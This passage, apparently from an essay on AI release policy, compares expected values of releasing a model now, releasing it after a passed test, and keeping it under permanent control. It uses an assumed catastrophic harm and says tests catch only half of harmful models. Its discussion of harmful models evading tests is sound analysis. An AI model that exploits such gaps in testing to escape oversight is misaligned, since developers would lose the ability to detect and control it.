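The calculation is least useful for a catastrophe. Suppose the possible harm is 5,000, its probability is 1%, and tests catch half of harmful models. Releasing now is worth −30, publishing after a passed test is worth about −8, and permanent control is best at 14. If the probability is 0.01% instead, releasing now is worth 19.5 and is the best plan. A developer cannot determine from the data record or any existing test of a model which probability is closer to the truth.
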